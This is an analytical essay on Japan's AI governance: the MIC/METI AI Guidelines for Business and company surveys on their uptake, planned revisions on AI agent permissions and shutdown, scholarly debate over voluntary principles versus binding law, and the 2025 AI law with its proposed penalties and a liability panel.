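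MIC and METI divide businesses into AI developers, AI providers and business users, and ask all three to follow ten common principles: human-centricity, safety, fairness, privacy, security, transparency, accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. In *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2* (2026), the ministries say they restructured the Social Principles in line with foreign texts, including the OECD's. The Conference had contributed to the Social Principles, but it was thus not the main source of the new framework.

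More of the Conference's work remains in the details. Safety, security, privacy, fairness, transparency and accountability each have a heading, as they did in its 2019 text. Human dignity, the warning about manipulating decisions and emotions, and help for users now come under human-centricity, and proper use comes under safety. Collaboration between AI systems, the Conference's most distinctive principle, no longer has its own heading. The intended audience no longer includes consumers, whom the Conference had counted among its "users".

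### How many companies use the guidelines?

MIC has published two online surveys on the new guidelines, both of companies that belonged to selected trade bodies. It published the first in *「AI事業者ガイドラインの普及・浸透及びAIガバナンスの取組状況等に関する実態把握調査」集計結果* (2024) and repeated the survey a year later with a larger group.

| | October 2024 | October–November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 80, from 70 companies | 120, from 112 companies |
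| Trade bodies | 3 | 5 |
| Knew the AI Guidelines for Business | 79% | 81% |
| Shared or used them company-wide | 19% | 35% |
| Had used them in AI governance | 40% | 46% |

These figures are probably too high for Japanese business as a whole. MIC picked trade bodies in which relatively many members develop, provide or use AI, and in 2024 IT and communications companies gave 61 percent of the answers. The increase in 2025 may partly reflect MIC's addition of two trade bodies to the sample. One was the AI Governance Association, whose members presumably take more interest in such guidance than most companies do.

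Using the guidelines could mean only circulating them. In 2024, 24 of the 80 respondents had written or updated internal rules in light of them. Only seven had used the accompanying checklists and worksheets, the parts meant to help companies turn principles into routine checks. Neither survey gives the share of all Japanese companies that have rules on AI.

The 2024 survey also contains the best evidence that the Conference itself changed what a company did, though it shows full adoption by only one company. This anonymous respondent based its published AI principles on the MIC texts of 2017 and 2019, then wrote internal rules to match. It now assesses the risks of each AI system at the planning stage.

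Another nine respondents, or 11 percent, had used one of the older texts but not the new guidelines. MIC grouped its own two texts with METI's in this question, so some of the nine may have used only METI's. But the nine exclude companies that had used both the old and new guidelines, so the number that had ever used the Conference's texts could be higher than nine.

Companies' priorities differ somewhat from the values in published principles. In 2025, MIC asked respondents to pick up to five aspects of governance they considered most important. Security came first with 67 mentions, followed by false information (59) and privacy (48). Only 11 picked bias in AI models, and six picked explaining how they follow the guidelines, although nearly all the Japanese guidelines in the 2022 review had emphasised fairness and accountability. The comparison is imperfect because the survey and the review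 covered different groups of companies, and respondents could pick only five aspects.

A broader survey is under way. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026, *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版 AIエージェントの権限や停止の対策を体系化*), the two ministries began sending questions to members of 32 trade bodies in October 2026, and MIC also surveyed local governments.

### Reaching small companies

Neither published survey breaks down its answers by company size, so they don't show how many small companies know the guidelines. The written comments suggest why small companies might struggle to follow them. In the 2024 survey, one small company said telling all its staff about the guidelines was fairly easy, but it had not built proper checks into its development work. When it worked for a client, the client controlled the data and how the system ran.

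Other respondents found the text too long, abstract or technical and asked for a short version. A few worried about cost. One provider feared that following voluntary rules could put it at a disadvantage against competitors that ignored them.

One of the opinions MIC collected for the March 2026 version asked it to keep the growing document usable for local governments and small businesses. MIC and METI drafted a separate guide for organisations that are only starting to set up AI governance. But 日本時事新聞 reports that the 11 company examples in the appendix still came mostly from IT companies and from those that develop or provide AI. The ministries plan to add examples from smaller companies and other industries.

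### The revision for AI agents

MIC and METI have revised the guidelines about once a year. Version 1.2, dated 31 March 2026, was the first to define AI agents, describing them as systems that perceive their environment and act autonomously towards a specific goal. It also defines physical AI, such as robots that use sensors and AI models to decide how to move. According to the minutes of METI's panel from that February, one view was that the guidelines could mention agents but should leave definitions and specific risks to a later year. The ministries included both, but at a fairly basic level.

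The Conference's role has narrowed. According to MIC, its AI governance sub-panel has done most of the work on the guidelines since fiscal 2025, while the Conference approves important decisions. The sub-panel's 32 members include employees of Fujitsu, SoftBank, Google, Microsoft Japan and NEC. Some companies that might adopt the guidelines therefore help write them, which makes it even harder to tell who influenced whom.

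On 30 October 2026, the sub-panel began work on the next version. The secretariat considered version 1.2's advice on agents too basic and poorly organised, and proposed spelling out what each kind of business should do. To limit an agent's permissions, for instance, developers would restrict the data the model can consult, providers would minimise the agent's access to tools, and business users would regularly check that the agent had not exceeded its authority. To deal with abnormal behaviour, developers would build in a mechanism to stop the agent, providers would monitor the whole service, and business users would decide in advance how to shut it down.

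This would help companies see what adopting the guidelines involves. But the list for business users is long, and 日本時事新聞 doubts that small companies and local governments could manage all of it. The proposal is only a basis for discussion.

A separate working group has been revising the section on AI risks since August. It had moved from a list of risks to a draft classification by its third meeting, but the secretariat's papers are not public, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ 事務局資料は3回とも非公開* (2026). The Conference is due to consider the full revision in early March 2027, with publication planned for later that month.

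Some of the proposals resemble the Conference's 2017 advice to developers on shutdown and on interactions between systems. For example, the secretariat has asked the sub-panel whether the guidelines should cover several AI agents working together. But the resemblance may be a coincidence, since according to 日本時事新聞 the proposals' sources are recent guidance from cybersecurity agencies, the US standards institute NIST and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

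## How have scholars judged Japan's principles-first approach?

Scholars disagree about whether Japan was right to publish voluntary AI principles first and leave binding law for later or for particular sectors. The law professor Souichirou Kozuka found gaps in the 2017 developer guidelines, especially on liability. James Wright, who studies the ethics and governance of AI, went further and called the government's work on AI ethics "ethics-washing". Hiroki Habuka, Tagui Ichikawa and Kyoko Yoshinaga have defended voluntary guidance as well suited to both the technology and Japan.

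But the defenders concede several of the critics' points, and in November 2026 the government moved towards penalties and began to review liability for AI. This suggests that principles were not enough for the most serious risks, though it does not show that starting with them was a mistake.

### Kozuka on what the guidelines left out

Kozuka classifies the developer guidelines as "state-induced self-regulation", in which the government prompts companies to regulate themselves. In some Japanese industries a statute leaves the detailed rules to companies, and in others companies commit to one interpretation of a statute, but AI had no statute of its own. On Kozuka's reading, the government feared that an early law could stifle AI but still wanted the public to trust the technology.

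This is unsurprising given Japan's record on liability. Strict liability makes a company pay for harm even if it was not negligent. Some European countries have used it to win public acceptance of a new technology. Japan did the same for mining and nuclear power, but its later strict liability laws mostly responded to pollution that had already spread.

Kozuka mainly criticized the Conference for what it left out. It told developers to test their systems before release but did not say whether a developer who skipped the tests would be liable for an accident. It also wanted developers to build in safety, security and privacy "by design", without explaining how anyone would enforce this. Kozuka objected to its narrow idea of accountability, which likewise left legal responsibility open.

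If the guidelines had no legal force, industry could have written its own. Kozuka suspects that the government stepped in to give developers a "safe harbour", because all nine principles address developers. Following official guidelines might not free a developer from liability after an accident, but it could help show that the developer had no bad motive. AI systems operate across borders, so this protection would be more useful if other countries accepted the same guidelines, which may be one reason Japan promoted them abroad.

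The theory is plausible, but Kozuka infers it from the wording and cites no drafter or court decision. The protection would also be modest, since a developer can be negligent without any bad motive.

The silence on liability is easier to defend for cars. A transport ministry study group on accidents involving automated vehicles concluded in March 2018 that the existing compensation scheme needed some changes but no radical overhaul. So another part of the government was already working on liability in one of the areas where AI could most obviously injure people, though the wider question of AI liability remained open.

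Kozuka sat on the Conference, but apparently not while it was writing the developer guidelines. The membership list that the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published with the guidelines in July 2017 does not include him. He appears on a later, undated list and was still a member in March 2025. His article does not mention any membership, and he may have joined before or after he wrote it.

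### Wright on ethics-washing

Ethics-washing usually means publishing ethical principles to delay regulation. Wright's *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan*, published online in 2023 and in print in 2024, analyses official reports and policy documents from 2014 to 2023. It also draws on three interviews with committee members, held in English in 2021 and lasting about an hour each.

Wright argues that Japanese policymakers tend to treat "ethical, legal and social implications" as a separate task that follows research and development, so ethicists help the public to accept a technology instead of changing what engineers build. Wright adds that the government valued principles partly for prestige, so being seen to lead mattered more than changing what companies did. The government could also overlook existing harms, such as discrimination, by attaching the risks to an imagined future society.

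Not all of this concerns the Conference. The table separates Wright's main charges by target.

| Charge | Main target | Wright's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Principles lack detail and enforcement | The government as a whole, including the Conference | The published texts |
| Principles serve prestige, largely at home | The Conference and the wider government | English versions and presentations abroad; the domestic audience is an inference |
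| "AI network" was a bid for territory | MIC, through the Conference | One interviewee |
| Society must adapt to AI | The Social Principles | Their call for an "AI-Ready Society" |
| Few women wrote principles that promise equality | Mainly the Social Principles; the Conference in a footnote | Membership figures |
| Present discrimination goes unaddressed | The Japanese Society for AI and the wider government | The society's guidelines, which omit the sexism that prompted them |

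The criticism about enforcement clearly applies to the Conference, which wanted non-binding guidelines and wrote nothing about penalties. But Wright's complaint that the government gave few concrete details or definitions of key terms is too broad, because the developer guidelines include a section of definitions and a commentary, and the utilization guidelines add practical examples.

The criticism about discrimination also applies less to the Conference than to the learned society. In 2017, the Conference asked developers to guard against prejudice in training data, and it later made fairness a principle for users. Wright's criticism about human rights is stronger. The Conference referred to international human rights law in the developer guidelines but did not specifically mention human rights in the 2019 text.

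The article's sharpest passage compares the government's conduct to gaslighting and is about the Social Principles. They describe a society without gender barriers, yet women made up only 13.8 percent of the council that wrote them. The Conference had an even smaller share of women, but it had not promised such a society.

Three interviews can support claims about how the committees worked. One interviewee recalled that the council behind the Social Principles considered a ban on military AI, in keeping with the clause of Japan's constitution that renounces war. Most members hesitated because the subject was so political, and the council dropped the idea to make international agreement easier. This is useful evidence, though from one person, that disagreements can be missing from a published text.

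The interviews are much weaker evidence of the government's motives. All three interviewees had helped write the principles, and none of them could speak for the Japanese public. Wright therefore hedges the claim about a domestic audience with "perhaps".

The term "ethics-washing" fits only if the principles delayed regulation that might otherwise have come. Ichikawa writes in *Norms in New Technological Domains* (2025), a paper for the US think tank CSIS, that Japan had almost no debate about strong rules for AI across all sectors. If so, there was little regulation to delay. The principles might themselves have reduced the demand for rules, but neither Ichikawa nor Wright shows this. Wright's narrower claim, that Japan's principles lacked mechanisms for putting them into practice, is more convincing. The Conference came close to this view in 2022, when it concluded that the problem with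 AI principles was their effectiveness.

### Rivalry between ministries

Wright's interviewee saw MIC's phrase "AI network society" as a move in a "political struggle between three ministries". METI could claim AI as an industry, and the education and science ministry could claim it as a technology.

Kozuka and Ichikawa offer better evidence than this one account that the ministries' authority overlapped. Kozuka notes that Japanese officials traditionally thought it improper to enter another ministry's territory, but that modern problems made overlaps normal and the Cabinet Secretariat gained more power to coordinate. Ichikawa argues that only MIC and METI have real expertise in AI, and that the Cabinet Office, which writes strategies for the whole government, mostly borrows staff from those two for short periods. Ichikawa blames such structural problems for the repeated revisions of Japan's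 AI strategy between 2017 and 2022.

Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, describes a more orderly arrangement, in which MIC wrote principles to secure public trust and METI translated them into business practice. This matches what the two ministries published, but their roles may have been less clearly divided at the time. Companies had three sets of guidelines to consult until April 2024, when the ministries published the merged text that the government's AI Strategy Council had requested in June 2023.

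### The case for voluntary guidance

The defenders' first argument is that detailed, fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. Habuka made this argument before the 2023 G7 summit in CSIS's *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation and Its Impact on the 2023 G7*, and added that such rules may stifle AI. METI had concluded in 2021 that binding requirements across all sectors were "unnecessary at the moment", and preferred what it called agile governance, in which officials, companies and others keep revising voluntary guidance.

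The European Union's experience gives this argument some support. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Act entered into force in August 2024 and that the EU later revised the schedule for several of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

But the Conference's own guidance was slow to change. The Conference had promised regular reviews of the developer guidelines, yet they stayed in place for almost seven years before MIC and METI replaced them. The replacement was updated twice in its first year. Voluntary guidance can therefore adapt faster than law, but only if someone keeps revising it.

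Ichikawa and Yoshinaga also argue, partly in reply to the complaint about enforcement, that voluntary guidance suits relations between Japanese companies and ministries. Yoshinaga writes that companies tend to follow official guidelines because ignoring them could damage their reputation, lose them government support or lead to stricter rules. Ministries also invite leading companies onto the panels that write guidelines, which implicitly commits those companies to the result.

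These pressures exist, but neither author measures how well they work. Yoshinaga says many technology companies were already following the three older guidelines, but gives no number. In MIC's October 2024 survey, fewer than a third of respondents had written or updated internal rules in light of the new guidelines. The new guidelines were only six months old, so this isn't strong evidence against Yoshinaga, but it doesn't suggest that compliance is nearly automatic.

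Ichikawa concedes that the approach works only for unintentional risks, and mainly in large companies. Guidelines often fail to reach smaller businesses, and malicious users will ignore them. The concession is significant because Ichikawa's paper had Japanese government funding, and one would expect it to favor the approach.

The last argument is that Japan combines voluntary guidance with binding law where a sector needs it. Habuka notes that large online platforms must disclose the main factors behind their search rankings, and that firms using algorithms for high-speed trading must register and manage their risks. Prabhakar and colleagues recommend judging a country's laws and guidance together, because looking only at the best-known document can miss both strengths and gaps. It would therefore be unfair to treat the Conference's principles as Japan's whole policy.

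However, many of the sector reforms were meant to let companies use AI more freely. Habuka's examples include legal changes that allowed automated cars on public roads and let credit companies use AI to set limits. Certified operators of industrial plants may now go up to eight years without stopping work for safety inspections, while others must stop every year. These reforms may be sensible, and some come with safety conditions, but they address a different need from the one the critics raised.

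Habuka also describes a gap much like the one Kozuka had found. Someone harmed by AI can sue for negligence, but it is hard to establish who was negligent when a system's output is unpredictable. Japan's product liability law eases the victim's burden of proof but covers only tangible objects, so it may apply to a robot but not to the AI program that runs it. Sector rules had not closed this gap five years after Kozuka's article.

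### The AI law of 2025

Japan's first general law on AI changed the approach only slightly. In February 2024, a team from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party had outlined a bill that would require companies with advanced AI systems to notify and report to the government. Ichikawa thinks the party mainly wanted to avoid criticism that Japan lacked adequate laws if such systems caused trouble somewhere in the world.

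The law that parliament passed on 28 May 2025 was milder. It mostly promotes AI and contains no penalties. The government can investigate misuse, ask companies for information and give them guidance. The law also created an AI headquarters under the prime minister. Ichikawa worries that this body lacks expertise and could become one more division within the government.

*Why Japan chose to promote AI rather than regulate it* (KeAi Publishing, 2026) summarises a review in *Risk Sciences* by Shuo Wang and Hiromi Yokoyama that explains this emphasis. Wang and Yokoyama argue that Japan's most urgent problem was too little use of AI, at a time of labour shortages and ageing computer systems. After the law passed, personal use of generative AI rose sharply, and companies' trial use came close to international levels. But small companies did not close the gap with large ones in deploying AI. Promotion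 makes AI cheaper to try, but it does not give a small company the capital, staff or managerial authority to replace its systems.

Wang and Yokoyama agree with Yoshinaga that Japanese companies often treat voluntary guidance as a real constraint, but warn that such guidance gives weak protection against rare events with severe consequences. They also fear that a law devoted to promoting AI could make it harder to regulate later, although the government can adjust its AI plan every year without amending the law.

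Ichikawa explains Japan's preference for soft law partly by public optimism about AI, but Wang and Yokoyama report that public trust in AI is notably low. Both claims can be true, since people may be relaxed about the distant future of AI and still distrust the systems they encounter today. Low trust still complicates the defence of Japan's approach, because self-regulation was supposed partly to create public trust, and there is no sign that the Conference's principles created much of it.

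### Penalties and a liability panel

*Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), by the news agency Jiji Press, reports that a government panel outlined a bill to amend the AI law on 27 November 2026. The bill would strengthen the state's powers, introduce penalties, and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. According to Jiji, the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. The government wants to finish the bill soon but has not yet submitted it to parliament.

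The plan could mean that voluntary principles failed, or that law followed principles as intended. The second reading fits the statements of METI and Yoshinaga better than those of the Conference. METI had ruled out general requirements only "at the moment", and Yoshinaga wrote that the government might need stronger rules if companies did not behave responsibly. But the Conference insisted in 2017 that its principles were not a step towards regulation.

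Jiji cites rapid advances in AI, a rise in cyberattacks and a view that the state's authority was weak as background to the bill. It does not mention companies ignoring the principles on fairness, transparency or privacy. So the bill is not good evidence that those principles failed in ordinary business, but it is better evidence for Ichikawa's point about malicious users and Wang and Yokoyama's warning about severe events. Also, the bill's likely targets are American companies, which may be less sensitive than Japanese ones to informal pressure from a ministry.

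None of these authors identifies harm that an earlier law could have prevented, which a critic would need to do to show that Japan should have legislated earlier. The bill also gives less reason to fear that the 2025 law would block later regulation, since the government proposed penalties only eighteen months after parliament passed that law. Parliament could still reject or weaken the penalties.

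The case for earlier action is stronger on liability. On 24 November 2026, a panel of twelve experts began discussing legal responsibility for AI and relief for people it harms, according to Jiji's *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability* (2026). The immediate reason was the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping and booking travel. If an agent buys the wrong thing or fails to cancel a hotel room, current law leaves unclear whether the user, the service provider or the developer is responsible. Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister for digital transformation, said the aim was to avoid "a vacuum of responsibility".

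Agents make the question more pressing, and the Conference could hardly have settled the details in 2017. But agents do not fully explain the delay, because Kozuka pointed out the omission of liability in 2018 and Habuka had described the gap in product liability law by 2023. The panel's chair, the University of Tokyo law professor Joji Shishido, was deputy head of the Conference's sub-group on principles for developers in 2017, according to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The panel hopes to report as early as June 2027, almost ten years after the Conference published the guidelines that left liability out.
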